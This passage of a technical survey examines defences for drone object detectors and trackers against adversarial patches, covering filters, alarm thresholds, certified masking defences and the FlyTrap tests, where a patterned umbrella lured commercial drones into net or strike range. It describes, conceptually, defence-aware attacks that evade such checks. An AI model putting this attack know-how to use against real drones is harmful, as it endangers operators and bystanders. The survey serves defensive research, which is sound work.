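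ODDR's results with natural-looking patches are mixed. On the INRIA photographs, average precision with ODDR was 65 per cent against these patches, compared with 82 per cent against the AdvYOLO patch. Yet ODDR reversed a slightly larger share of the successful attacks, 47 per cent compared with 44, while Jedi reversed 51 per cent. On CASIA, ODDR reversed 90 per cent of the attacks with natural-looking patches, so some of these patches clearly stand out statistically.

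*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which tested 94 types of patch on 11 detectors, attributes the difficulty of natural-looking patches to a data distribution that differs from that of other patches, whereas the usual explanation is that they lack fine detail. Training existing defences on its more varied collection of patches improved average precision by 15 points. In *Increasing Neural-Based Pedestrian Detectors' Robustness to Adversarial Patch Attacks Using Anomaly Localization* (2025), SAC at first achieved nothing against the patches used, so the researchers retrained it on real-world ones. An operator can also retrain SAC, but PatchBlock has no network to retrain, so its operator can only adjust a few settings.

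Small vehicles are another problem for a drone. The decal that Shrestha and colleagues simulated spans about 36 pixels when seen from their example height, and many vehicles in drone footage are smaller than that. A chunk of 50 by 50 pixels could contain the patch, the entire car and some of the road. The patch would hardly affect the chunk's statistics, and flattening the chunk would also flatten the car. On an otherwise empty road, the chunk containing the car may be the most unusual, whether or not the car carries a patch. PatchBlock's tests included no aerial images, so nobody knows how often this would happen. Smaller chunks would help but would make the filter even slower.

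### An attacker who knows the filter

In their preprint, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and the defence strategy. The conference version of *PatchBlock* replaces "defense strategy" with "other details". Neither version reports an attack optimised against the filter, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues concede that a defence-aware attack may reduce PatchBlock's advantage. All three patches tested come from methods published between 2017 and 2019.

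ODDR's tests included a simple defence-aware attack. An isolation forest provides no gradient for an attacker to follow, so the researchers restricted the average and spread of the patch's pixel values to those of ordinary parts of the image. Accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent, apparently without the filter, and was 76 per cent with it. The restriction therefore removed most of the patch's effect, but an attacker doesn't have to use one this crude.

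Liu and colleagues used a more effective method against filters without a usable gradient. The attacker runs the image through the filter, but when computing how to improve the patch, treats the filter as if it had changed nothing. This approximation was good enough to undo most of the benefit of three simple filters. The table gives mAP on xView, in per cent, with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels:

| Defence | Clean | Attack on the detector only | Attack on detector and filter |
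|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Smoothing | 21.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| SAC | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

SAC withstood a similar attack that targeted its own steps, largely because of the second round of training and the completed outlines. Without those two additions, its mAP under that attack was 11.1. SAC was less successful on printed patches, where the attacker did not know about the defence. In 138 photographs, it reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 to 3, but these are too few cases for a firm conclusion.

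The SAR tests also included an "adaptive" attack, in which a simulated drone followed a car. The attack was adaptive only in that the patch moved and changed size with the car, so the test doesn't show how SAR performs against an attacker who knows about it. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, attacks designed with knowledge of the defence can substantially bypass existing defences, though defences that have complex or random components, or that rely on properties common to all patches, remain relatively effective.

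PatchBlock might do better than JPEG compression because it relies on a property that patches supposedly share and its trees involve some randomness. However, it simplifies only the most unusual 1 per cent of chunks, so an attacker could lay a second, more garish sheet beside the car. If that sheet accounted for that entire 1 per cent, the filter would leave the patch on the roof untouched.

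## Detecting an attack and switching to a stronger defence

PatchBlock and the restoration network process every image, although most flights are never attacked. A drone could avoid much of this computation by using an alarm, a lightweight test that checks every image. The drone would run the more demanding defence only when the alarm detects something suspicious. But the alarm can also fail, either by missing an attack or by reporting one that isn't there.

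### An alarm based on the network's reasons

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) presents an early detector of adversarial attacks for a simulated quadcopter. The drone had learned to fly around obstacles to a goal 20 metres away using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and receives rewards for good ones. The network takes in depth images and the goal's bearing and distance, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate.

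The attacker knew the network and altered the depth images in 20 small steps. Attacks on five consecutive decisions, starting at a random moment, reduced the share of completed courses from 80 to 35 per cent. The drone completed 97 per cent of its courses without an attack when an extra safety layer steered it away from known obstacles, but this layer was off during the attacked flights, so comparing 97 with 35 per cent overstates the damage.

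The alarm looks at how much each input influenced the decision. It measures this with *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's result among its players:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a subset without input $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are available. Suppose the drone doesn't turn when it has neither the image nor the bearing. With the image alone it turns right at 20 degrees per second, with the bearing alone it turns left at 10, and with both it turns right at 5. Counting right turns as positive, adding the image changes the output by 20 if it comes first and by 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. The bearing's value is −12.5, and the two add up to the actual turn of 5.

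The depth images contain 163,840 values, far too many to try every subset, so Hickling and colleagues used an approximation called DeepSHAP. On clean images, the pixels with high scores tend to lie along the edges of obstacles. They expected an attack to shift influence from these edges to the altered pixels, and trained a second network to detect that shift.

The detector has two versions. One is a convolutional network that processes the scores as an image. The other takes scores from an inner layer of the flight network, where there are only 48 values, and tracks them over ten decisions with an LSTM, a network that can retain information from earlier steps in a sequence.

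| Alarm | Values scored per decision | Accuracy | Time to compute the scores | Time to classify them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 163,840 | 80% | 13.33 s | 0.162 s |
| LSTM | 48 | 91% | 0.019 s | 0.001 s |

The flight network needs about 0.05 seconds per decision. The LSTM alarm can keep up with it, at least on the computer that ran the simulation, but the convolutional alarm would check no more than one or two decisions before the drone finished its course.

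An accuracy of 91 per cent may still be too low for use in flight. The test contained equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs, so guessing would score 50 per cent. If the errors are spread evenly, the detector wrongly flags 9 per cent of clean inputs. One decision and its check take about 0.076 seconds, so the drone could run about 13 checks per second and would average more than one false alarm per second on clean inputs. In the procedure that Hickling and colleagues describe, the drone stops at every alarm, so it would make little progress.

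Some of the missed attacks may not matter. Only about 61 per cent of attacked inputs changed the turning rate by at least 30 degrees per second, and with an obstacle one metre ahead the attack changed nothing. Hickling and colleagues suspect that an attack with little effect on the decision also has little effect on the scores. A more useful test would count the harmful attacks that the alarm misses. It would also include an attacker who tries to keep the scores looking normal, which their test did not.

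### EdgeShield: two layers and a threshold

Later alarms need much less computation. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EdgeShield*, use only the first two convolutional layers of VGG-16, an old image classifier. Adversarial patches tend to produce unusually strong signals in these early layers. If $F_i(h,w)$ is the strength of signal $i$ at position $(h,w)$ and there are $C$ signals, the alarm goes off when

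$$\max_{h,w}\;\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}F_i(h,w) > \Theta$$

The developer sets the threshold $\Theta$ so that 95 per cent of clean images stay below it. This requires no attacked images or training.

Zhong and colleagues tested EdgeShield's alarm with patches built against five classifiers. They report F-scores, which penalise both missed attacks and false alarms, of about 97.4 to 97.6 per cent. An alarm that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean images would score 97.6 per cent on their balanced test set. EdgeShield therefore seems to have caught almost every patch, with false alarms making up nearly all its errors.

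However, the patches were large, covering about 6 per cent of the image, and were not designed to evade the alarm. An attacker can target the formula by adding a penalty for strong early signals when optimising the patch. The resulting patch might be weaker, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure by how much.

The check takes 1.1 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, 9.5 on a desktop Intel processor and 25.8 on an Apple processor. On the Apple processor it uses 0.175 joules per image, or 5.3 watts at 30 images per second, about half of what a VOXL 2 draws while running five networks. A version with only the first layer of MobileNet-V2 would need 1 watt, but its F-score against the most difficult patch was 83 per cent.

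An alarm can be accurate at finding patches and still be a poor defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found patch-detection accuracy unsuitable for comparing defences and used average precision and attack success instead. For an alarm, both depend on what the drone does after detecting a patch.

### Eighteen false alarms a minute

A camera that delivers 30 images per second produces 1,800 per minute. An alarm that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them would raise 18 false alarms a minute, or 360 in a 20-minute flight. At EdgeShield's false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would raise 90 a minute.

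This problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose one flight in a hundred meets an attacker, and the patch is in view for 10 seconds. Over the hundred flights, a detector that catches 97 per cent of attacked images and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent raises 291 correct alarms and about 36,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so an operator who sees them will soon ignore them.

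The usual remedy is to react only after several alarms in a row. If each image triggers the alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of images until $k$ alarms have occurred in a row is

$$N = \frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}$$

The same formula gives the time between false alarms and the delay in a real attack:

| Alarms in a row | Time between false alarms (1% of clean images flagged) | Delay if the alarm catches 97% of attacked images | Delay if it catches 50% |
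|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 seconds | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
| 2 | 5.6 minutes | 0.07 s | 0.20 s |
| 3 | 9.4 hours | 0.11 s | 0.47 s |
| 5 | 10.7 years | 0.18 s | 2.07 s |

Waiting for three alarms in a row before switching to the stronger defence adds very little delay if the detector is good. But if it catches only half the attacked images, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels nearly 5 metres before it switches.

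Successive images are not independent. A colourful market stall that triggers the alarm once will probably trigger it again a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose 1 per cent of clean images cause a false alarm, but after each false alarm the next image has an 80 per cent chance of causing another. Runs of at least three then occur 2.3 times a minute, compared with once in nine hours if the images were independent. This problem is inherent in the LSTM alarm, because consecutive checks share nine of their ten decisions. Developers should therefore measure false alarms on continuous flight video, because testing on a shuffled collection of photographs would make the rule look far better than it is.

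Requiring consecutive alarms also helps an attacker whose patch is visible only intermittently, since every image without an alarm resets the count. Reacting to three alarms within five images would tolerate such gaps but cause more false alarms. Consistency checks can also compare the detected objects themselves across images.

### What the drone should do next

In the tests by Hickling and colleagues, the drone stops after an alarm, and they acknowledge that finding the right response remains unsolved. They mention one alternative, from a 2017 study by Lin and colleagues, in which a program predicts the next image from earlier ones. If the real image differs too much from the predicted one, the program acts on the predicted image instead. This worked in simple video games, but Hickling and colleagues doubt that it would work in more complex surroundings.

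Hovering is the simplest response for a multirotor. It gives the drone time for a slower check and doesn't depend on the object detector, as long as GPS or visual-inertial odometry can hold the position. But the alarm may never end if the suspicious object stays in view, so an attacker could use a sheet of paper to keep the drone hovering until its battery runs low. A hover therefore needs a time limit and a second step for when that limit is reached.

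Climbing changes the view and may weaken the attack. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, greater height made a decal far less effective against a segmentation network. But real objects also look smaller from higher up, and the drone needs free airspace above it. During a landing, climbing is probably a sensible first reaction, because the danger lies below and the drone has just flown through the space above.

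A drone can return home by GPS without recognising anything on the ground, but it may still need its camera to avoid obstacles, and an attacker who can spoof GPS may be able to send it somewhere else. The drone can also hand over to a pilot, who can recognise an odd pattern on a car roof. The pilot needs a working radio link and a few seconds to understand the picture, so the drone should slow down or hover before handing over.

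How strongly a drone reacts to an alarm should depend on the consequences of a false one. A drone that counts parked cars can mark the affected images as unreliable and carry on. A drone that is about to land can reasonably break off the landing after a single alarm, because a second approach is a minor inconvenience compared with a crash.

### A proof by covering the image

The drone can also switch to a certified defence such as PatchCleanser, published in 2022 for image classifiers. PatchCleanser covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the classifier's predictions, so it doesn't need to find the patch.

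*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with a patch of 5 by 5. The program makes 36 copies of the picture, each with a black square of 9 by 9 pixels at a different position on a grid with steps of five pixels. Wherever the patch lies, one of the squares starts at most four pixels to the left of it and at most four above it. Because the square is nine pixels wide and high, it covers the whole patch, so at least one copy is free of adversarial pixels.

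The network classifies all 36 copies. If the answers agree, they match the one from the patch-free copy. If they disagree, the answers don't show which copy is patch-free, so the program takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds a second black square at every position in turn.

If the sign shows a speed limit of 30, the network might read 30 on one copy and 80 on the other 35 copies. If the first square covers the patch on that one copy, the network still reads 30 wherever the second square lies, so the program accepts 30. If the patch instead produces an 80 on only a few copies, then on each of those copies one of the second squares covers the patch and the reading returns to 30, so the program rejects the 80.

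This argument works only if the network can read the clean sign under every pair of squares. There are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations, including those with a single square. If all 666 answers are correct, the image counts as certified, and no patch of the stated size can change the result. In use, the program needs 36 network runs when the answers agree and up to 666 when they don't.

Using PatchCleanser with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8 per cent of the test images, because a black square in the middle of a sign hides the digits. Training the network on images with two black squares raised this to 60.0 per cent, and raised accuracy under an actual patch attack from 74.6 to 85.7 per cent. Accuracy under attack was 76.6 per cent without any defence, so PatchCleanser with the ordinary network was slightly worse than no defence. A landing pad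 with one small symbol in the middle would probably cause the same problem.

Certification requires the clean image and the correct answer, so a developer can do it only on a test set. In flight, nobody knows whether the current image belongs to the 60 per cent.

Newer work tries to reduce the number of runs. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round of masks, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks $n$ and not to $n^2$. However, their method needs many more masks. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 and masks of 48 by 48, their formula gives

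$$\left\lceil\frac{3\times 224}{48-32}\right\rceil\times\left\lceil\frac{2\times 224}{48-32}\right\rceil = 42\times 28 = 1{,}176$$

masks in their main setting, where six masks cover every possible patch position. That is more than the 666 combinations in the traffic-sign test.

Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent on ImageNet for this patch size, compared with 62.1 for PatchCleanser. However, their voting rule seems to have a gap. It accepts an answer that appears exactly six times and otherwise takes the majority answer. If the six patch-free copies give the right answer, and so does a seventh on which the mask hides all but one edge of the patch, the right answer appears seven times. The rule then takes the majority answer, which may be the attacker's, with 1,169 votes. The printed proofs show that the masks cover the patch but don't deal with this case, so the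 certified figures need to be read with caution.

### Certifying an object detector

An object detector is harder to protect, because one image can contain many objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line it blacks out one side and then the other, which produces 120 masked images. It runs the ordinary detector on these and on the original. A single patch of any shape lies entirely on one side of some of the lines, so some of the masked images don't contain it. The defence doesn't require the patch's size in advance.

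The same car may appear in dozens of masked images, each time with a slightly different box. The program drops a box from a masked image if a box from the original image covers more than 60 per cent of it, and merges similar boxes among the rest. An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a false box that causes the program to drop a good one. The proof limits what he can gain. If a box $b_m$ from a patch-free image disappears, the box that replaced it covers more than

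$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m\setminus b|}{|b|}$$

of the real object $b$, where the bars stand for area and $b_m\setminus b$ is the part of the box outside the object. If $b_m$ lies inside the object and covers half of it, the replacement still covers at least 30 per cent.

In the main tests, Xiang and colleagues counted an object as certified if at least one box was guaranteed to overlap it, even slightly. The next table shows the share of objects certified in PASCAL VOC photographs against a patch covering 1 per cent of the image, with the detector set to find 80 per cent of objects when there is no attack. DetectorGuard is an earlier certified defence that raises an alarm when it detects an attack.

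| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 61.9% | 32.7% |
| Close to the object | 49.8% | 25.1% |
| On the object | 21.5% | 12.0% |

ObjectSeeker can also guarantee the object's label, which lowers its figures by about 3 points. Clean average precision fell by only about 1 point. But a decal on a car roof belongs in the last row, where nearly four fifths of the objects have no guarantee. Results from the air would probably be worse, because in an image of 640 by 640 pixels the lines would be 21 pixels apart, and only one or two in each direction would cross a car 40 pixels long. Blacking out the side with the roof patch might leave only the bonnet visible.

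The guarantee also covers only one patch. For two smaller patches, Xiang and colleagues combined masks in pairs, which multiplied the computation, and could certify 5.1 per cent of objects with patches on them. An attack outside these limits can still succeed. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues covered a whole simulated scene with an adversarial texture. The share of people detected dropped by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 with ObjectSeeker.

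Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images per second with further optimisation and eight graphics processors, whereas a drone has one. YOLOv5s takes 19.2 milliseconds per image on a Jetson Orin NX, so 120 extra runs would take 2.3 seconds if the board processed them one after another. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 23 metres in that time.

### ARES: the expensive detector on demand

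In *ARES*, Park, Baek and Lee (2025) propose a system for self-driving cars that normally uses a fast detector without special protection and switches to a certifiably robust one when it detects an attack. The idea comes from *mixed-criticality* scheduling, in which a computer has a normal mode and an emergency mode, and a proof shows that the important tasks meet their deadlines in both.

The abstract of *ARES* reports a frame rate up to 8.9 times that of the baseline and a 40.8 to 62.9 per cent improvement in schedulability, based on the share of randomly generated task sets that pass the timing analysis. This account relies on the abstract alone, which doesn't name the baseline or the computer, or explain how the system detects an attack. The baseline is presumably the robust detector running on every image. If so, the gain reflects the time that switching saves when there is no attack,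 and is little evidence of speed during one.

The amount of computation saved also depends on false alarms. If a robust check adds 120 detector runs and the drone performs it on a share $q$ of its images, the drone averages $1+120q$ runs per image. False alarms alone raise this average to 2.2 runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and to 7 at EdgeShield's 5 per cent. Waiting for several alarms in a row before running the check reduces the average, but the drone flies unprotected while it waits.

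On the Orin NX, the drone would still have to wait over 2 seconds for each robust result, even if the average frame rate is higher. The timing analysis in ARES therefore matters more for flight safety than the gain in frame rate. The analysis also has to cover the switch itself, when the old task may still be occupying the processor, and ARES includes a manager for this transition. Slowing down or hovering before the switch would make the deadline easier for a drone to meet.

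### When the alarm is the target

The guarantee fails if an attacker can fool the alarm. While the alarm is silent, the drone uses its ordinary detector, which has no such guarantee. The attacker can therefore bypass ObjectSeeker with a patch that hides the car from the ordinary detector without triggering the alarm. If the alarm is simple, like EdgeShield's, the attacker can optimise the patch for both goals at once.

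A certified alarm would close this gap. DetectorGuard comes with a proof that, for certain objects, it either finds the object or raises an alarm. A drone could use it to trigger ObjectSeeker, but an object would be safe only if both proofs covered it. When the patch is on the object, DetectorGuard's proof covers only 12.0 per cent of objects, so the combination can't cover more. According to Xiang and colleagues, DetectorGuard roughly doubles the detector's running time and raises false alarms on 1.4 to 5.2 per cent of clean images. With false alarms on 5.2 per cent of images, the combination would average about eight ordinary detector runs per image. That is far fewer than the 121 needed to run ObjectSeeker on every image, but still too many for an Orin NX to process 30 images per second.

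An attacker can also trigger the alarm on purpose. A single garish sheet beside the road may be enough to switch the drone to its slower, robust detector. If the drone keeps flying at full speed, the switch has the same effect as a latency attack. Limiting how long the robust mode lasts would restore the frame rate, but a patient attacker could then predict when the ordinary detector will return.

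To save time, Xiang and colleagues also suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some of the images. If the drone does this on a fixed or random schedule, an attacker has no trigger to fool. YOLOv5s leaves 14.1 milliseconds free per image on the Orin NX at 30 images per second. If ObjectSeeker used all of that time, it could check one image about every 5.4 seconds. The result would come too late to avoid obstacles, but a drone hovering above its landing pad could wait for it before descending.

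## Checking the track against other evidence: the FlyTrap tests on commercial drones

A drone following a walking person has to keep moving, so it can't wait for a slow check as a drone hovering over its landing pad can. It can still check its track of the person against other evidence, such as earlier images, a second network's output or its own movements.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker can mislead the tracking stage on commercial drones. They used an umbrella with a printed pattern to make a drone fly towards the person it was following, close enough for someone to net it or knock it down. The team, from the University of California, Irvine, presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

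### Following a person by the size of a box

The user marks a person on the screen, and the software stores that part of the image as a template. In each new image, a tracking network searches around the last known position for the area that best matches the template, and outputs a box and a confidence score. The controller moves the drone to keep the box in the middle of the image, and forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. According to Xie and colleagues, keeping the box the same size is the most common way for such drones to control their distance from the person.

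The method relies on the geometry of a pinhole camera. An object of height $s$ at distance $d$ appears in the image with a height of

$$p = \frac{fs}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall at a distance of 12 metres is 150 pixels high. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone follows until it measures 150 pixels again.

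The box also shrinks if the tracker locks on to something smaller than the person. Suppose it settles on an area 0.9 metres high. At 12 metres this area measures 75 pixels, as a whole person would at 24 metres, so the drone flies forwards. The box reaches 150 pixels at a distance of 6 metres, and the drone stops there. In general, if the box covers a height $s'$ instead of $s$, the drone moves from its original distance $d_0$ to

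$$d = \frac{s'}{s}\,d_0$$

Xie and colleagues derive an equivalent formula, $d = \lambda r d_0$, where $r$ is the size of the box relative to the umbrella and $\lambda$ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person. They define both as ratios of areas but treat them as ratios of lengths in the proof. For ratios of areas, the formula should be $d = d_0\sqrt{\lambda r}$. If the umbrella is as large as the person and the box covers half the umbrella's area, the drone ends up at 71 per cent of its original distance, rather than the half they state. The flight tests don't depend on this formula.

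Raising the confidence threshold offers little protection against this attack. Unlike a patch that hides a car, this attack works only if the tracker reports high confidence, because the controller ignores uncertain results. The attacker therefore optimises the pattern for high confidence as well as a small bounding box.

### Ten flights with each drone

Xie and colleagues flew each of the three commercial drones ten times. The Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres from the person, while the other two have a factory-set distance of about 2 metres. The team counted how often the drones came within three distances of the person: 9 metres, the range of a net gun; 6 metres, where an attacker could interfere with the drone's depth cameras; and 0.5 metres, where the person could hit it with the umbrella.

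| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

The team also demonstrated the consequences, catching a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocking down a HoverAir with the umbrella.

The percentages are rough because each drone was tested in only ten flights. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26 to 88 per cent, and eight in ten with 44 to 97 per cent, so the Neo and the HoverAir may be equally vulnerable. The distances are also approximate, because an observer walked alongside the drone and read its position from markers on the ground.

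The tests included a control missing from Du and colleagues' flights. None of the drones reacted in ten tests with a plain black umbrella, so the pattern was responsible for the reactions in the other tests, not simply an umbrella covering the person.

The team had no access to the makers' software, so this was a transfer attack. Only one of their printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and the table gives its results. An attacker who picked a pattern without testing it would probably do worse, but anyone can buy the same model of drone and test patterns on it. The successful pattern vaguely resembles a standing person, so a filter that searches for unnatural textures might not remove it.

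Xie and colleagues report success rates of up to 100 per cent on a drone they built themselves, whose tracker they knew. The drone did not fly. Someone carried it towards the umbrella until the tracker's box regained its original size. The seven starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so if they were evenly spaced, four of the seven runs met the 9-metre criterion before the attack began. The 0.5-metre results are more meaningful. Two patterns designed to keep working as the drone approaches brought it that close in every run, and the other four never did.

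### Why the Mini 4 Pro never crashed

Xie and colleagues suspect that the Neo and the HoverAir lack a check that the Mini 4 Pro performs on the state of its tracking. Without it, the lighter drones would rush after the shrunken box and hit the umbrella. They cite DJI's developer documentation as evidence that the check exists, but they did not observe it at work or switch it off for comparison.

The starting distance could also explain much of the difference. To come within 0.5 metres of a person 1.8 metres tall, a drone has to lock on to an area no more than 45 centimetres high if it starts at 2 metres, and no more than 7.5 centimetres high if it starts at 12 metres. The pattern used on the commercial drones was also one of the four that never brought the team's own drone, which had no special protection, within 0.5 metres.

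But the distance doesn't explain everything. The Mini 4 Pro halved its distance in only three flights, while the Neo cut its distance to a quarter in six. Momentum may have contributed, because a light drone that starts 2 metres away and brakes late has little room to stop. The pattern may also have been less suited to the Mini 4 Pro's tracker.

Even if DJI's check prevented crashes, it didn't keep the drone out of range of a net gun. Ten flights without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26 per cent. Flying all three drones from the same distance would be a better comparison, though the factory settings may not allow it.

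### Three checks that an attacker can satisfy

Xie and colleagues tested three published defences that look for inconsistencies in a track. One of them, PercepGuard, checks whether the box moves and changes shape as its object class would. A small LSTM predicts the class from the boxes in the last ten images, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction isn't "pedestrian".

VOGUES checks the tracker's output against other networks. A separate object detector, YOLOv3, has to find the person in roughly the same place as the tracker does, with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Another network estimates the positions of the person's limbs, and an LSTM classifies whether their movement is natural. If either test fails, VOGUES raises an alarm.

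For both defences, the team first used the ordinary attack and then a defence-aware one. Against PercepGuard, the new pattern gives the false box the proportions of a person. Against VOGUES, it also targets the detector and the network that estimates the pose. These are the average alarm rates over four trackers:

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal following | 0.7% | 3.7% |
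| Person with an ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Ordinary attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Defence-aware attack | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard is practically useless against the defence-aware attack. VOGUES still raises many alarms, but it raises even more for an ordinary umbrella, so the operator can't tell from an alarm whether there is an attack. Xie and colleagues retrained the LSTM in VOGUES because the original isn't public, and the original might perform somewhat differently.

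The third defence, VisionGuard, predicts the drone's speed from its recent flight and raises an alarm if the real speed deviates too much. This works against attacks that make detections flicker, because the vehicle then moves jerkily. But a tracker produces a smooth sequence of boxes even when it follows the wrong thing. In a simulation, the attack triggered no alarm at any threshold, including thresholds at which normal following triggered one. This test used only one attacked flight and one normal one, each about 13 seconds long.

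Satisfying the checks did not weaken the attack much. Xie and colleagues measured its strength as the share of images in which the tracker confidently placed a small enough box on the umbrella, averaged over many thresholds. They describe the loss as within 10 per cent, but the largest drop was from 50.8 to 40.6 per cent, a fifth of the original strength. Against one tracker, the attack's strength rose from 35.6 to 51.1 per cent.

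Despite these results, drone makers still have some reason to add such checks. The tests of the defence-aware patterns added the umbrella pattern to video digitally, and the attacker knew every network involved. The umbrella that fooled the commercial drones was not optimised to satisfy any check, so PercepGuard or VOGUES might have flagged it. Patterns built on one tracker transferred badly to others, with average scores of 13.1 per cent for the simpler design and 4.0 per cent for the one that keeps working at close range. A second network that the attacker doesn't know could therefore be much harder to fool than the YOLOv3 in this test, but nobody has measured this.

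### Refusing to approach

VOGUES may also be more useful if its alarm only stops the drone from flying closer. The drone could still follow the person sideways or at its current distance, and wouldn't have to determine whether the umbrella is adversarial. For example, it could stop approaching whenever at least three of the last ten images triggered an alarm. If the table's percentages are shares of images and alarms are independent between images, this rule would block the approach 0.5 per cent of the time in normal following and 96 per cent of the time under the defence-aware attack.

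The best defence-aware pattern triggered alarms in only 32.4 per cent of cases, which would reduce the 96 per cent to 68. Successive images are also not independent, so an attacker might get several seconds in a row without an alarm. The drone would also often fail to approach someone with an ordinary umbrella. That is acceptable for a drone that films a hiker, but a police drone could lose a suspect on a rainy day.

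The extra networks also take time to run. VOGUES runs a full object detector and a pose network in addition to the tracker. A drone could save computation by running them only on every fifth image. In a screen recording of one attack, the Mini 4 Pro was flying forwards at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, a combined speed of 5.6 metres per second. At that speed, a drone whose tracker processes 20 images per second would travel 1.4 metres between checks. PercepGuard needs much less computation, because its input is ten boxes with four numbers each.

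Repairing the image before tracking is slower still. In 2020, Jia and colleagues published a defence for trackers that removes adversarial noise step by step, using the network's gradient during flight. Xie and colleagues consider it impractical for drones, although they did not time it. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so each step takes about as long as three ordinary runs. With ten steps, a tracker that normally needs 50 milliseconds would need about 1.5 seconds. It could then lose the person, because it searches only around the last known position. Jia and colleagues also designed the method for faint changes to all pixels, not for printed patterns. Xie and colleagues know of no certified defence or adversarial training made specifically for such trackers.

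### More frames and more cameras

Extending a check over more frames helps only if the attack is brief. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), patches that misled vision-language models for self-driving cars typically caused errors lasting six to eight consecutive frames. A rule that accepts a result once three to five frames agree would have accepted these errors. An attacker can keep an umbrella pointed at the drone for longer than any practical check could run.

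*AD²* (2026), another defence for self-driving cars, looks for inconsistencies between cameras as well as between frames. Its trained network compares images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. This should work best if an attacker alters the data from one camera. A real umbrella looks much the same to neighbouring cameras, so their images would agree. A small drone with a single forward camera could use only the comparison between frames.

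### Measuring the distance independently

The umbrella changes the size of the box but not the distance to the person. A laser or ultrasonic rangefinder measures that distance by timing a pulse's return, so the drone can compare the measurement with the distance calculated from the box. At the start of the attack in the first example, the rangefinder would measure 12 metres, while the distance calculated from the box would be 24 metres.

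An attacker can shrink the box gradually, so that the drone keeps moving closer while the distance calculated from the box stays near 12 metres. A rangefinder limits how close the drone can get before the alarm goes off. If the drone accepts a difference of 30 per cent between the measured and calculated distances, the alarm goes off once the real distance falls below 12 / 1.3 = 9.2 metres. For a drone that follows at 2 metres, it would go off at about 1.5 metres. The check would also be useful without an attacker, because the box shrinks in the same way when a person crouches to half their height.

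Xie and colleagues did not test a distance sensor as a defence. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) suggests comparing the camera with GPS, motion or depth sensors before the drone acts on a track, and rejecting physically implausible movements, but notes that neither is easy on light consumer drones. It reports that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. The later Pro and Pro Max have a rear-facing one, which would not detect an umbrella in front of the drone.

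Sharifi and colleagues object that combining several sensors or networks takes more computing power than small drones have. That is plausible for a laser scanner that produces thousands of points per image, but a simple rangefinder returns a single number, which takes almost no computation to compare with the box. They also warn that specially shaped objects can deceive several kinds of sensor at once, though an object that changes the travel time of a laser pulse is harder to make than a printed pattern.

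Stereo cameras are a weaker independent check because they also rely on image patterns, and repeated stripes can cause depth errors. Xie and colleagues chose 6 metres as one of their thresholds because an earlier attack, DoubleStar, can project false depth into a drone's stereo cameras from that range. An attacker could use the umbrella to pull the drone that close, then use a projector to disable the sensor that should prevent the collision.

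### A minimum distance in the flight controller

Instead of looking for an attack, the flight controller can enforce a minimum distance, whatever the tracker reports. It has to begin braking early enough. A drone with speed $v$, reaction time $L$ and braking rate $a$ needs

$$vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

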